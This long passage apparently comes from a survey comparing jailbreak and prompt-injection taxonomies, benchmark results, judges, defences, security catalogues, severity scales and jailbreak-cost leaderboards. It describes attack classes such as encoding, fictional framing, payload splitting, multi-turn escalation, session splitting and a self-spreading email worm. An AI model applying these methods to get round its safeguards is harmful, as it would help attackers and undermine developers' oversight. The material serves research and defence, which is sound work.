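| Changed from safe to harmful | 20.4% | 21.2% |
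| Changed from harmful to safe | 4.2% | 20.3% |

The attacks hardly changed the open models' overall rate of harmful answers, because they prevented almost as many as they added. On Ministral-8B, the rate fell from 55.2% without attacks to an average of 24.8% with them.

Hong and colleagues attribute many of these changes to models failing to follow the rewritten request. In two of their four examples, the model returned an empty answer, and in another it decoded a hidden word but didn't carry out the task. In the fourth it refused, which could mean its safety training worked. Attacks that disguise or split the request were more likely to remove harmful answers from open models than attacks that use a language model to search for wording, and this held no matter which single method the researchers left out. But a persuasion attack in ordinary language also changed 27.8% of cases from harmful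 to safe, so difficulty reading disguised text can't be the whole explanation.

The gap between 20.3% and 4.2% also overstates the difference between the two groups, because the open models gave many more harmful answers without an attack. The attacks removed about 56% of the harmful answers that open models gave without an attack, and about 41% of those that hosted models gave. The similar rates of change from safe to harmful understate the difference. The attacks produced harmful answers to about 33% of the requests that open models handled safely without an attack, and to about 23% of those that hosted models handled safely.

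A low ASR can therefore mean either that a model is safe or that it couldn't do what the prompt asked, as with GPT-3.5 and Base64 in Wei and colleagues' tests.

### How one method can change a class's rank

Hong and colleagues also sorted the black-box attacks into four groups based on their first taxonomy. The table shows each group's average attack success rate against defended models, with the lowest and highest rates for individual methods in brackets.

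| Group | Methods | Hosted models | Open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disguising the request | 5 | 14.0% (2.4–29.8%) | 19.3% (9.0–29.6%) |
| Searching for wording with a language model | 5 | 11.8% (5.4–20.5%) | 23.9% (15.5–47.5%) |
| Splitting the request or hiding its purpose | 5 | 9.6% (3.0–15.9%) | 20.1% (10.0–33.3%) |
| Supplying the start of the answer | 1 | 3.7% | 15.6% |

The methods within each of the first three groups differ from one another more than the group averages do. Disguise led on hosted models by 2.3 percentage points, but was 1.7 points behind when CodeChameleon was excluded. Searching with a language model led on open models by 3.9 points, but was 2.0 points behind when GPTFuzzer was excluded.

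The paper's confidence intervals don't account for this problem. The researchers calculated them by repeatedly resampling the 100 requests while keeping the models and methods fixed. Estimating a success rate for a whole class would also require a representative sample of its methods, but the researchers favoured methods with public code that they could adapt to their tests. The averages describe the methods they chose, and there is no good reason to expect a new method in the same class to do equally well.

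The same method's success rate can vary widely between models. CodeChameleon succeeded 94% of the time on GPT-4.1 and 68% on Claude Sonnet 4, but no more than 36% on Gemini 3 Flash. A model's average can also hide a weakness to a particular method. Attacks on GPT-5.2 succeeded 4.7% of the time on average, but GPTFuzzer succeeded 41.8% of the time.

Some attacks also depend on a second language model that helps write the prompt. Hong and colleagues ran one such attack, ABJAttack, on the open model Qwen3-8B with four helpers, and it succeeded 27%, 42%, 44% and 61% of the time. Two of the helpers sometimes refused. The attack also succeeded on different requests with different helpers, so counting a request as a success if any of the four worked would give an attack success rate of 88%.

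### Defences and the cost of blocking too much

A defence can achieve a low ASR by blocking nearly everything, so Hong and colleagues also tested the defended models on harmless tasks. On hosted models, their output filter reduced the ASR from 26.5% to 2.7%, more than any other black-box defence. It also lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions from 89.2% to 28.6%.

The design of the output filter explains much of this. It replaces any answer that doesn't contain a phrase from a list of refusal phrases, and many good answers don't contain one. The input filter applies the same check to the user's request, with similarly bad effects on ordinary tasks. These results are a poor guide to filters that classify the meaning of a text, such as Anthropic's.

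A defence that assesses the user's intent balanced safety and usefulness better on the open models. It reduced the ASR from 37.9% to 6.9%, while multiple-choice accuracy fell by 4.0 points. Scores on two tests of following instructions fell more, by 9.9 and 11.7 points.

Defences can also make a model less safe. With RPO, which adds an optimised safety prompt, 17.7% of attacked requests went from a safe answer to a harmful one. Fewer went the other way, so the ASR rose by 3.2 points under the main judge. RPO had no clear effect under HarmBench's judge and gave a small improvement under a judge that only looks for refusal phrases.

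### What the judge was shown

The main judge in these tests is a language model that receives only the answer. It can recognise harmful text without the attacker's request, but it can't determine whether the answer fulfils that request. The HarmBench judge also receives a description of the behaviour to look for, and testers have to choose that description.

Hong and colleagues saved Qwen3-8B's answers to ABJAttack with each of the four helpers, then ran the HarmBench judge on them twice. The judge marked 83% to 94% of the answers as harmful, depending on the helper, when it received the full attack prompt as the description, but only 3% to 18% when it received the original request. The 27% to 61% reported earlier came from the judge that received only the answers.

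The choice of method changed the ranking as well as the rates. The helper with the highest success rate under the other two methods came third of four when the judge's input included the attack prompt. For every helper, the same judge reversed its verdict on at least 71% of the answers, whereas two different judges in Rao and colleagues' experiment disagreed on 39% of outputs.

Each version of the judge makes recognisable mistakes. The judge given the attack prompt marked one answer as harmful, although the model had only analysed a suspicious character described in the prompt. The judge given the original request failed to flag an answer about a dangerous technical task because the attack had changed the question. That second answer might not count as a success even if it is harmful, because the formal definition of a jailbreak compares the answer with the original request.

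Hong and colleagues don't have human labels for these answers, so they can't say which rate is closest to the truth. Their main results come from the judge that sees only the answer, and they also report where the other judges disagree.

### Attacks spread over a conversation

All of these tests by Hong and colleagues are single-turn. Some attacks make several attempts, but each starts a new conversation. Xu and colleagues allowed up to 20 turns, and their multi-round attack had the second-highest average ASR, so single-turn tests may miss some of the most effective attacks.

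Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026) classify multi-turn jailbreaks in *SoK: Intent-Oriented Systematization of Multi-Turn LLM Jailbreaks*. Their literature search, completed in August 2026, found 45 methods, which they sort by how the attacker organises a harmful goal over time. A method can have more than one label.

| Class | How the attacker organises the goal | What a defender has to examine |
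|---|---|---|
| Dialogue escalation | Earlier turns make a later request seem acceptable | Usually the whole conversation |
| Strategy refinement | The attacker plans an approach or revises it after seeing the answers | From one turn to several linked conversations, depending on the method |
| Trajectory branching | The attacker explores several related conversations and uses what each reveals | The related conversations together |
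| Session splitting | The attacker requests harmless-looking parts in separate sessions and combines them elsewhere | The separate sessions together |

The last column makes this taxonomy useful to defenders. A filter that checks one message at a time may classify every message correctly and still miss an attack by dialogue escalation. Even a filter that reads whole conversations can miss session splitting, such as the "mosaic prompt" that Glukhov and colleagues described.

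Two reviewers agreed on the labels for 40 of the 45 methods and settled the other five by discussion. Most disagreements were about whether the attacker revised the strategy during the attack or only beforehand, and whether several conversations were coordinated.

Li and colleagues tested whether longer conversations work simply because they give the attacker more attempts. They compared asking directly, repeating a refused request with small changes, and gradually moving from a harmless topic to the harmful request. On GPT-4o, the success rates were 12%, 18% and 71%. The other three models showed the same pattern, which suggests that the order of the conversation matters as well as its length.

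A second experiment gives more mixed evidence. It tested whether asking steadily more harmful questions before the final request works better than asking repeated mild ones. Escalation worked better on five of seven models, but repetition did just as well on the other two.

Li and colleagues didn't run such experiments on branching or session splitting because they found no suitable implementations whose parts they could test separately. Their account of what a defender must examine for those two classes comes from analysing how the attacks work, not from measuring how well any defence detects them.

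## Security catalogues and severity ratings for jailbreaks

Security organisations classify attacks so that defenders can report them in the same terms and decide what to fix first. Their catalogues cover many of the attacks researchers have tested, but mostly sort them by the damage they cause or by what the attacker wants and controls, rather than by how the prompt is worded.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

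Computer security traditionally describes damage using three properties of information. Confidentiality means only authorised people can see the information, integrity means nobody has altered it without permission, and availability means authorised people can get it when they need it. An intruder who copies a hospital's records violates confidentiality, one who changes a patient's blood type in the records violates integrity, and one who locks the records until the hospital pays a ransom violates availability.

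*A Security Risk Taxonomy for Prompt-Based Interaction With Large Language Models* (Derner, Batistič and colleagues, 2024) classifies attacks by whether they compromise confidentiality, integrity or availability, and by whether they target the user, the model or a third party. It covers black-box attacks, which work through prompts and responses. The taxonomy first circulated in 2023.

In attacks on the user, someone interferes with the conversation. An eavesdropper can read it (confidentiality), or an attacker can change a lawyer's request for precedents so that the model invents cases (integrity). An attacker can also block a prompt, or pad it so that the answer is too long to use (availability). None of these attacks requires the model to misbehave. Encrypting the connection would prevent eavesdropping and tampering in transit, whichever model is used.

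Derner and colleagues class prompt injection as an attack on the model's integrity because it makes the model carry out tasks it wasn't intended for. Jailbreaks are harder to classify. Someone who gets a chatbot to write a scam email hasn't read any secrets, altered anyone's data or interrupted the service. This could still count as an integrity violation, since the model is behaving in a way its developer tried to prevent. But the target is also ambiguous, because the attacker defeats the model's safeguards while the person who loses money is a third party. This ordinary jailbreak therefore seems to fit two of the taxonomy's classes, which are supposed to be mutually exclusive.

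### NIST, MITRE and OWASP

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has dealt with part of this problem by adding a fourth goal to the triad. Its current taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), classifies attacks by whether they aim to disrupt availability, violate integrity, compromise privacy or enable misuse. "Misuse enablement" means deliberately getting round restrictions that a system's owner has placed on its use. The definition doesn't specify which uses are harmful, so it applies regardless of what a developer has chosen to forbid.

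NIST (2025) also sorts attacks by what the attacker controls. In a "direct prompting attack", the attacker is the system's main user and only needs to be able to send it prompts. A jailbreak is a direct prompting attack meant to get around restrictions on the model's output. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker controls something the model will read, such as a web page. Goals and capabilities are separate axes, so the same kind of attack can appear under several goals, and indirect prompt injection appears under all four.

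Willison (2024) complained that an earlier edition misclassified jailbreaking as a type of prompt injection. The 2025 edition partly corrects this by treating jailbreaks and direct prompt injections as two overlapping kinds of direct prompting attack. Elsewhere, it still gives the example of an attacker who injects a jailbreak to override the developer's instructions.

MITRE's catalogue, ATLAS, has two main levels, tactics and techniques. A tactic is what the attacker is trying to achieve at some point in an attack, and a technique is a way of achieving it. MITRE links tactics in ATLAS to their counterparts in ATT&CK, its older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems, so a security team can describe an attack on a model in terms it already uses.

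OWASP publishes a ranked list of the ten main risks for language-model applications. Prompt injection comes first, and the 2025 edition describes jailbreaking as one form of it, the classification Willison objected to.

| Catalogue | What it sorts by | Purpose | Place of jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST taxonomy | The attacker's goals and capabilities | Common terms for later standards and guidance | A direct prompting attack that enables misuse |
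| MITRE ATLAS | Tactics and techniques | Assessing threats and planning tests from realistic attacks | A separate technique |
| OWASP Top 10 | Importance of the risk | A checklist for application developers | A form of prompt injection |

These differences would affect any count of jailbreaks. If someone downloads an open model and retrains it so that it no longer refuses anything, this is a jailbreak under MITRE's broad definition. NIST calls it "fine-tuning circumvention" and lists it separately, since the attacker needs control of the model. Under OWASP's description it isn't a jailbreak, because nobody has sent the model a prompt.

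The borrowed tactics don't always fit jailbreaks either. MITRE lists "defense evasion" as one reason for jailbreaking a model, and its July 2026 data release begins the definition of that tactic with attempts to "avoid being detected by AI-enabled security software". That describes getting past a filter reasonably well, but safety training doesn't detect attackers, and a user who talks a model out of a refusal may not be hiding anything.

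### The promptware kill chain

Analysts of ordinary malware often describe an attack as a "kill chain", a series of stages at which a defender might stop it. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to attacks on language-model applications. It uses the word "promptware" for prompts that behave like malware, divides an attack into seven stages, and records which stages occurred in 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026.

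| Stage | What happens | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | The attacker's text reaches the model | 36 |
| Privilege escalation | The model does something it was trained or told not to do | 33 |
| Reconnaissance | The injected prompt makes the model find out what data and tools it can use | 1 |
| Persistence | The instructions survive in a memory or document that the model will read again | 17 |
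| Command and control | The attacker sends the compromised application new instructions | 2 |
| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other agents, applications or users | 11 |
| Actions on objective | The attacker gets the intended result, such as stolen data | 36 |

In this scheme, prompt injection is the first stage and jailbreaking the second. Morris II, an experimental worm from 2024, shows how they lead to the later stages. The attacker's text arrived in an email, a role-play jailbreak got the email assistant to follow it, and the text stayed in the email database, where the assistant could retrieve it later. The assistant then copied it into outgoing messages, which infected other people's assistants. A developer who couldn't prevent the jailbreak might still have stopped the worm by limiting what the assistant could put into outgoing mail.

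Brodt and colleagues present the stages as an aid to thinking and accept that attackers may skip or merge them. Their second stage, privilege escalation, is much broader than jailbreaking in the sense of defeating safety training. For EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, they count the assistant's automatic mixing of outside content into its context as privilege escalation. This didn't require the model to abandon a refusal, so not all 33 incidents in the table are jailbreaks.

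They argue that attacks have become more elaborate. In the abstract, they count at least 21 of the 36 attacks as having four or more stages, but in the introduction they count at least 15. Their table lists 22, which supports the higher figure. Attacks averaged 2.7 stages in 2023, 3.8 in 2024 and 4.0 from 2025 onwards, so most of the growth had happened by 2024, and the 2023 average is based on only three cases. Many of the entries are also demonstrations by researchers, who have good reason to publish something more elaborate than the last attack, so the trend may reflect changes in research more than changes in what criminals do.

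A jailbreak that only produces forbidden text uses few of these stages. Brodt and colleagues consider early jailbreaks of this kind to have had limited impact, because people could generally find the same information elsewhere. That reasoning is weaker for a model that can find previously unknown software flaws, and none of these catalogues has a way to record whether an attacker could have got the same help elsewhere.

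### How CVSS scores a software flaw

Security teams usually rate the severity of flaws in ordinary software on the 0-to-10 scale of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Version 4.0 came out in 2023, but the arithmetic is easier to follow in version 3.1.

An analyst first answers four questions about how easy the flaw is to exploit: how closely the attacker has to approach the system, whether the attack needs unusual conditions, whether the attacker needs an account, and whether a victim has to do something. Three more questions ask how badly an attack would damage confidentiality, integrity and availability. The last is whether the damage spreads beyond the part of the system responsible for the flaw. Each answer has a fixed numerical value. If the damage doesn't spread, the formulas are

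impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

exploitability = 8.22 × V × K × P × U,

where C, I and A are the three kinds of damage and V, K, P and U are the answers about exploitation. The score is the sum of the two, rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10. If the impact is zero, so is the score.

Suppose anyone on the internet can read a company's whole database without an account, but can't change it. The exploitability is 3.9, the maximum. High damage to confidentiality has the value 0.56, which makes the impact 3.6 and the score 7.5, or "high". If the attacker could also alter and delete everything, the impact would be 5.9 and the score 9.8, or "critical".

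CVSS doesn't measure the content of a model's answer, which is what matters most about a jailbreak. A jailbreak that produces a scam email would probably score zero, because the confidentiality, integrity and availability metrics measure damage to the system, and the system isn't damaged. An analyst could argue that the jailbreak compromised the model's integrity, but then the score would be the same whether the model had written a swear word or instructions for a weapon.

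A known limitation of CVSS is that its base score describes how bad an attack would be and how easily someone could carry it out, but not whether anyone is likely to try. Security specialists later developed EPSS, which estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days, and SSVC, which uses a decision tree to recommend how urgently to act. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* draws lessons for scoring jailbreaks from the history of all three.

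### Anthropic's draft severity scale

The dispute over Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 made the lack of a scale for jailbreaks more than a technical matter. According to Resilient Cyber, Anthropic announced on 30 June that it was restoring access to the model and proposed that the industry agree on a way to score jailbreaks. A draft was public by 3 July, when *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reported on it. Anthropic says it worked on the draft with partner companies and received feedback from the government. One aim is to let developers and governments discuss the risk from a particular jailbreak in consistent terms.

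The draft covers only cybersecurity. It has five levels of Cyber Jailbreak Severity, from CJS-0 ("informational") to CJS-4 ("critical"), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The top score is for output at the level of a domain expert, or that greatly speeds up experts' work, with severe consequences if misused.
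- Breadth is how many different targets, tasks or types of attack the same technique works on. If it works on only one vulnerability, the score is 0.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill it takes to get from the technique to a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A jailbreak that is already public gets full marks.

The sum of the scores gives a provisional level, which assessors can raise but not lower. They can raise it, for instance, if a narrow and unreliable jailbreak has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

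Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in a common logging library that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found it that month, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large. If a jailbroken model finds it today, when every scanner detects it, the gain and the severity level are both zero. CVSS gives the flaw itself the maximum base score of 10 in both cases.

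This is a sensible way to measure what a jailbreak adds, but it makes the rating depend on other companies' products. If a rival released an equally capable model with weak safeguards, attackers would gain less by jailbreaking Fable, and the same technique could be rated a level lower. Each developer could then cite the others' models as a reason to rate its own jailbreaks as minor, even though together they had made the capability easier to get.

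Adding up the scores can also hide important differences. A jailbreak that greatly helps experts but is known only to one trusted researcher can get the same total as a weaker one that is widely available online. The two need different responses, so publishing the four scores along with the level would be more informative.

The draft narrows what people were arguing about in June. Katie Moussouris denied that getting Fable to fix flawed code was a bypass at all. Anthropic now lists secure coding and fixing simple or already identified flaws as benign, but says its filters should block finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find. On this scale, the disagreement would depend largely on whether Fable's output was beyond what other models could provide. Testers could check that by giving the same code to other models.

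### The Frontier Model Forum's proposal and its critics

In November, the Frontier Model Forum proposed a rating system for the industry. The Forum dates from July 2023. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI appointed its first director, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024 (Frontier Model Forum, *Publications*). *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) describes the proposal as similar to CVSS, with grades for the capability an attacker gains, the scope of the jailbreak and how easy it is to deploy. These grades correspond closely to the first three axes of Anthropic's draft.

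0DIN's earlier scheme, *Jailbreak Evaluation*, also follows CVSS, but it rates a jailbreak as more severe the more models and vendors it affects, whereas Anthropic's breadth axis counts the tasks a technique works on. A jailbreak that gets ten companies' models to give the same piece of unremarkable advice would score high on 0DIN's measure and low on Anthropic's. 0DIN's measure seems more useful for deciding whom to warn about a jailbreak, and Anthropic's for deciding how worried to be about it.

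A shared scale also leaves open who does the scoring. Adam Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, he complains that developers listen to reports but dispute the severity of jailbreaks, set their own timetables for repairs and don't guarantee to act. The article also says that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. A scale could make disputes over severity more precise, but it won't settle them if the company whose model failed also decides the score. An industry body made up of those companies isn't an obvious choice to decide it either.

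### The cost of breaking four models in July 2026

FAR.AI instead measures how much an attacker would have to spend to find a jailbreak that works reliably. Its technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard*, covers four companies' models, which FAR.AI tested in or shortly before the week of 13 July 2026.

The researchers built their attacks from 67 techniques, most of them adapted from published research, code repositories and online forums. They used software to generate 1,000 random combinations, and an experienced tester designed another 500. The test set contained 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Running every combination on every request would have cost too much, so the researchers first tried each combination on a small sample of requests and continued only with those that did well.

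They call a jailbreak "universal" if it succeeds on more than 75% of the requests in at least one domain. This is narrower than the usual meaning, which the US think tank CNAS (2026) extends to requests in unrelated domains.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
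| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

About one random combination in 16 was universal on Grok, and in the cyber domain alone the estimated cost fell to $24. The expert's combinations were universal 77% of the time on Grok and 46% on Gemini, 12 and 26 times the random rates. But they mostly did best in the domains where random ones did (a rank correlation of 0.93 over ten pairs of model and domain). Cheap random testing may therefore be enough for a developer to find where its safeguards are weak.

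The dollar figures estimate what a search with FAR.AI's software would cost, not what anyone charges for a jailbreak. For the two models where the search found no universal jailbreak, $14,000 is a statistical lower bound. With no successes in 1,000 random combinations of techniques, the true share that are universal jailbreaks could still be as high as about 0.4% (95% confidence interval). The techniques allow more than 100 million combinations, so hundreds of thousands of them could work.

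The counts for Grok and Gemini are probably too low, because the automated judge was strict. Three evaluators based on a small OpenAI model had to agree before an answer counted as harmful. People checked 600 answers, and against their labels the judge missed 23.6% of the real successes and wrongly counted 2.3% of the failures. If those rates applied to every jailbreak, one with a true success rate p would have a measured rate of

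0.023 + (0.764 − 0.023)p,

which exceeds 75% only if p is above about 98%. In biology the judge missed 33% of successes, so even a jailbreak that always worked would typically score about 67% and fail to qualify.

The error can't be quite that uniform, because ten of the expert's combinations passed the threshold for universal jailbreaks in biology on Grok 4.3, the previous version. A judge presumably misses fewer answers when they are detailed and explicit. Still, the fall from ten to none between Grok 4.3 and 4.5 is weaker evidence of better biological safeguards than it looks.

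The test also left out adaptive attacks, which revise a prompt based on the target's responses. *AI Security Leaderboard* notes that these can be particularly effective against the most robust models but cost much more to run. The automated attack on Anthropic's filters that Zhu and colleagues reported shows why passing this test doesn't mean that a model is secure.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary for a general audience, concludes that every weakness FAR.AI found can be fixed with defences other companies already use. The results for Claude and GPT make this plausible. But FAR.AI didn't add those defences to Grok or Gemini and repeat the test, so it hasn't shown how much they would help or how many harmless requests they would block.

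Other models have done worse than these four. In an earlier FAR.AI test, *Security Stress Test* (2026), low-skill attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every domain. One already public jailbreak, written for the previous DeepSeek model, worked without changes.

### Newer models and the Safety Index

Google and OpenAI have replaced their models since July. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt, which may take several turns, will succeed. For requests about chemical weapons, it was 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra, both released in November 2026. These per-attempt rates can't be compared with FAR.AI's counts of universal jailbreaks.

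FAR.AI's costs and these rates do not reflect how many harmless requests the safeguards block. This matters for Fable 5 because Anthropic deliberately gave its cyber filters a wider safety margin than those of earlier models, and accepts that they will block many harmless requests as a result.

On 1 December 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis launched an index that penalises models both for answering harmful requests and for refusing harmless ones. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) describes the five evaluations that the index combines. Four are adapted from public benchmarks, and the fifth is the company's own test of whether models still refuse harmful requests under common jailbreak techniques. The score averages the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and the share of harmless ones that it answers, with more weight on the refusals. A model that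 refuses 95% of harmful requests and answers 80% of harmless ones therefore ranks above one with those figures reversed.

The index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, such as chemical weapons and threats to children. Artificial Analysis left out bias, manipulation and other areas where the right answer is a matter of judgement. That choice should make the scoring less controversial, but it also excludes many of the borderline requests that make filters hard to design.

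The index is a better guide to which model to use than to how hard a model is to break. Most of the score comes from other tests, so a model could do well overall and still have a jailbreak that someone can find for $58. Artificial Analysis also tests closed models through their developers' own services, with whatever filters those include, but runs open models without any separate safety classifiers. This is realistic, because anyone who downloads an open model can leave the filters out, but a closed model's higher score may be due to its filters rather than to better safety training.

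## The same attacks under different taxonomies

Computer-security researchers had trouble with their own taxonomies long before language-model jailbreaks existed. In *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws, with Examples*, Landwehr, Bull and colleagues (1994) classified 50 documented flaws by how and when each entered the system and where in the system it was. A programmer's accidental mistake in an operating system's file-handling code, for example, would be inadvertent by origin, source code by time of entry, and file management by location.

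Landwehr and colleagues wanted the classes under each question to exclude one another and together cover every flaw, but accepted that this was often impossible at finer levels of detail. Whether something is a flaw can depend on context. Letting users install their own programs seems unsafe in an air traffic control system, they noted, but forbidding it on a personal computer would be ridiculously strict. They didn't think a taxonomy could be neutral, because it "implicitly embodies a theory" of whatever it classifies.

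Howard (1998), in *Security Incidents on the Internet*, developed a taxonomy and used it to analyse 4,299 incidents from 1989 to 1995. The records came from the CERT Coordination Center, a US organisation that helps people respond to attacks. Howard and Longstaff then designed a common language for incidents that organisations could fit their own more specific terms into. CTOvision's *A Common Language for Computer Security Incidents*, a summary of their 1998 report, lists several tests of a good taxonomy. The classes shouldn't overlap, they should together cover every possibility, and their definitions should be clear and precise. You can check clarity by having different people classify the same cases and comparing their answers.

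Bishop and Bailey (1996), in *A Critical Analysis of Vulnerability Taxonomies*, wanted every flaw to have a unique place in a taxonomy, as a species does in biology. Researchers could then count the known flaws in each class and decide where to focus. But when they classified two flaws under three earlier schemes, every scheme allowed more than one classification.

The answer can depend on the level at which someone describes the flaw. Suppose a privileged program checks that a user may write to a file and then opens it, but the user swaps the file for another between the two steps. At the level of the program, this is a naming error, because the file's name now refers to something the program never checked. At the level of the operating system, it is a serialization error, because checking and opening should have been a single uninterruptible step. Both descriptions are correct, and the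 Protection Analysis project of the 1970s, whose scheme was one of the three, had a class for each.

### How the schemes compare

The next table covers the main research taxonomies that sort jailbreaks or prompt injections into named classes. It leaves out the security catalogues and the groupings made by software.

| Scheme | Axis | Classes | Labels per attack | Source of the classes | Agreement between labellers |
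|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | Similar attack on software | 3 | One or more | Computer security | None known |
| Wei and colleagues | Cause in training | 2 | One or more | How developers train chat models | None known |
| Rao and colleagues | Level of language, with intent separate | 5 | One or more | Linguistics | None known |
| Schulhoff and colleagues | Technique | 29 | One or more | Earlier papers and a contest | GPT-4 matched the researchers about 75% of the time |
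| Yu and colleagues | Strategy of the prompt | 5 | One | Reading 448 prompts | Kappa of 0.87 between two people |
| Peláez-González and colleagues | Region of training data | 4 | One | Wei and colleagues' causes, extended | None known |
| Giarrusso and colleagues | Technique | 7 | One or more | Earlier taxonomies and a student exercise | GPT-5 found 26% of the researchers' labels on average |
| PIAtlas | How the text is built | 6 | One or more | Six decisions that a model makes | Kappa of 0.95 between Claude and one author |
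| Chu and colleagues | Whether and how the request's wording changes | 6 | One | Published methods | None known |
| Xu and colleagues | Dominant mechanism | 7 | One | 34 published attacks | None known |
| Hong and colleagues | Access and method, with vulnerabilities separate | 9 vulnerabilities, plus attack methods | One or more | 272 studies | None known |
| Li and colleagues | How the attacker organises a goal over time | 4 | One or more | 45 published methods | Two reviewers agreed on 40 of 45 |

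Only two rows have a figure for agreement between two people applying the same classes. The kappa for PIAtlas is higher than Yu and colleagues', but it compares a model with someone who helped design the scheme. It pools 1,800 yes-or-no decisions, six for each of 300 templates, and ranges from 0.90 to 0.97 for individual classes. Rao and colleagues report a kappa of 0.6, but it measures agreement on whether an attack had worked, not on which level of language it used.

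Some axes are also easier to agree on than others. Labellers can see that a prompt is encoded, but they can only guess whether the model's safety training included encoded requests. Two labellers using Wei and colleagues' causes might therefore read a prompt the same way and still disagree about the model's training.

Most of these schemes no longer require an attack to belong to only one class, which is reasonable if the attack has several parts. Landwehr and colleagues had the same problem classifying a malicious program that leaks data through a hidden channel. Someone probably planted the program on purpose, but the channel was probably an accident, so they treated the case as two flaws.

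### An encoded request in a fictional scene

Suppose someone sends a model an encoded request set in a fictional scene. Applying the definitions in six of the schemes gives these classes for the two parts of the attack:

| Scheme | Encoding | Fictional scene |
|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | Obfuscation | Virtualisation |
| Wei and colleagues | Mismatched generalisation | Competing objectives, at least if the scene also dictates how the answer begins |
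| Rao and colleagues | Orthographic | Pragmatic |
| Xu and colleagues | Flaw or shuffle, if the encoding is dominant | Strategy, if the scene is dominant |
| Hong and colleagues | Obfuscation, exploiting poor handling of unusual formats | Exploits willingness to play roles |
| PIAtlas | Obfuscation | Scenario framing |

A few of these placements require interpretation. Kang and colleagues tested misspellings and synonyms but, according to Damianakis and Psounis, only conjectured that encoding would work too. PIAtlas covers the attack only if the attack overrides the instructions of an application or its user. A labeller would probably add a third label, instruction manipulation, because the request is an instruction.

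Kang started from software, Rao from linguistics, and Damianakis and Psounis from a model's decisions, but all three schemes separate this attack's encoding from its fictional framing. A researcher could therefore translate the attack's labels from one scheme to another without losing much information.

The translation fails with Xu and colleagues' scheme because a labeller has to choose either the encoding or the fiction, and it may not be clear from the text which is dominant.

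The PIAtlas data give an estimate of how much such a choice matters. About 634 of the 4,663 benchmark templates contain scenario framing, and 482 of these also contain social engineering. If labellers had to choose one label for those 482 templates and always chose social engineering, scenario framing would fall from about 14% of all templates to about 3%, and a tester might conclude that the benchmarks hardly cover it. If they always chose scenario framing, social engineering would fall from 29% to 19%.

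The loss is larger for attacks from the LLMail-Inject contest. The contest templates contain an average of 2.3 classes each, not counting instruction manipulation. A scheme that kept only one label per attack would discard at least 56% of these labels.

Using several labels records both parts of the attack but doesn't show which one made it work. If the encoded request in its fictional scene succeeds, a multi-label table counts a success for both classes. To separate their effects, a tester would also have to send the encoded request without the scene, and the plain request within it. If neither works, the attack depends on the combination, and counting a success for each class separately would be misleading.

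### Payload splitting in five schemes

The labels for payload splitting vary more. Kang and colleagues put it in the same class as code injection because they looked for a similar attack on software.

Wei and colleagues looked at what safety training was likely to have covered. In one of their versions of the attack, GPT-4 picks out the terms to split. They treat the result as obfuscated text, a case of mismatched generalisation.

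Damianakis and Psounis also classify payload splitting as obfuscation, but they base this on which part of the text the attacker changes. Splitting keeps the meaning of the request but makes the request harder for a filter to read. They identify two techniques in Kang and colleagues' version, splitting the text and writing the instruction as code, and classify both as obfuscation.

Rao and colleagues classify attacks by level of language. They call Wei and colleagues' automated version orthographic, presumably because it changes how words are written. But they describe "code injection", the other half of Kang and colleagues' class, as mostly semantic and possibly pragmatic. The two halves of what Kang and colleagues consider a single class can therefore fall on different levels of language.

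Hong and colleagues sort black-box attacks by method, so they class payload splitting as decomposition, meaning that the attacker breaks a request into parts.

The label can change again if the parts arrive separately. When an attacker spreads them over several messages, PIAtlas still counts the splitting as obfuscation but treats the sequence of messages as delivery, which it doesn't classify. If the parts go to separate sessions, the model never joins them, and Li and colleagues call this session splitting.

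Most of these answers are compatible, like the two descriptions of the swapped file. But two schemes' labels for an attack can later diverge, even when the schemes use the same word. If a developer trained a model to refuse split requests, payload splitting would no longer exploit mismatched generalisation in that model, but it would still count as obfuscation under PIAtlas. The differences also affect comparisons of success rates. A rate for "obfuscation" would include payload splitting under PIAtlas but not under Kang and colleagues' scheme, so the two rates would cover different sets of attacks.

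### Published mappings between schemes

Rao and colleagues compare their levels of language with several other schemes. They classify Wei and colleagues' individual methods rather than the two causes, which don't correspond to the levels. Wei and colleagues explain prefix injection, refusal suppression and popular role-play jailbreaks by competing objectives, but Rao and colleagues class them as morpho-syntactic, semantic and pragmatic respectively. They list two other methods, one of which asks for unrelated poems, as both orthographic and pragmatic without explaining why. The double listing may be deliberate, since their scheme allows several labels.

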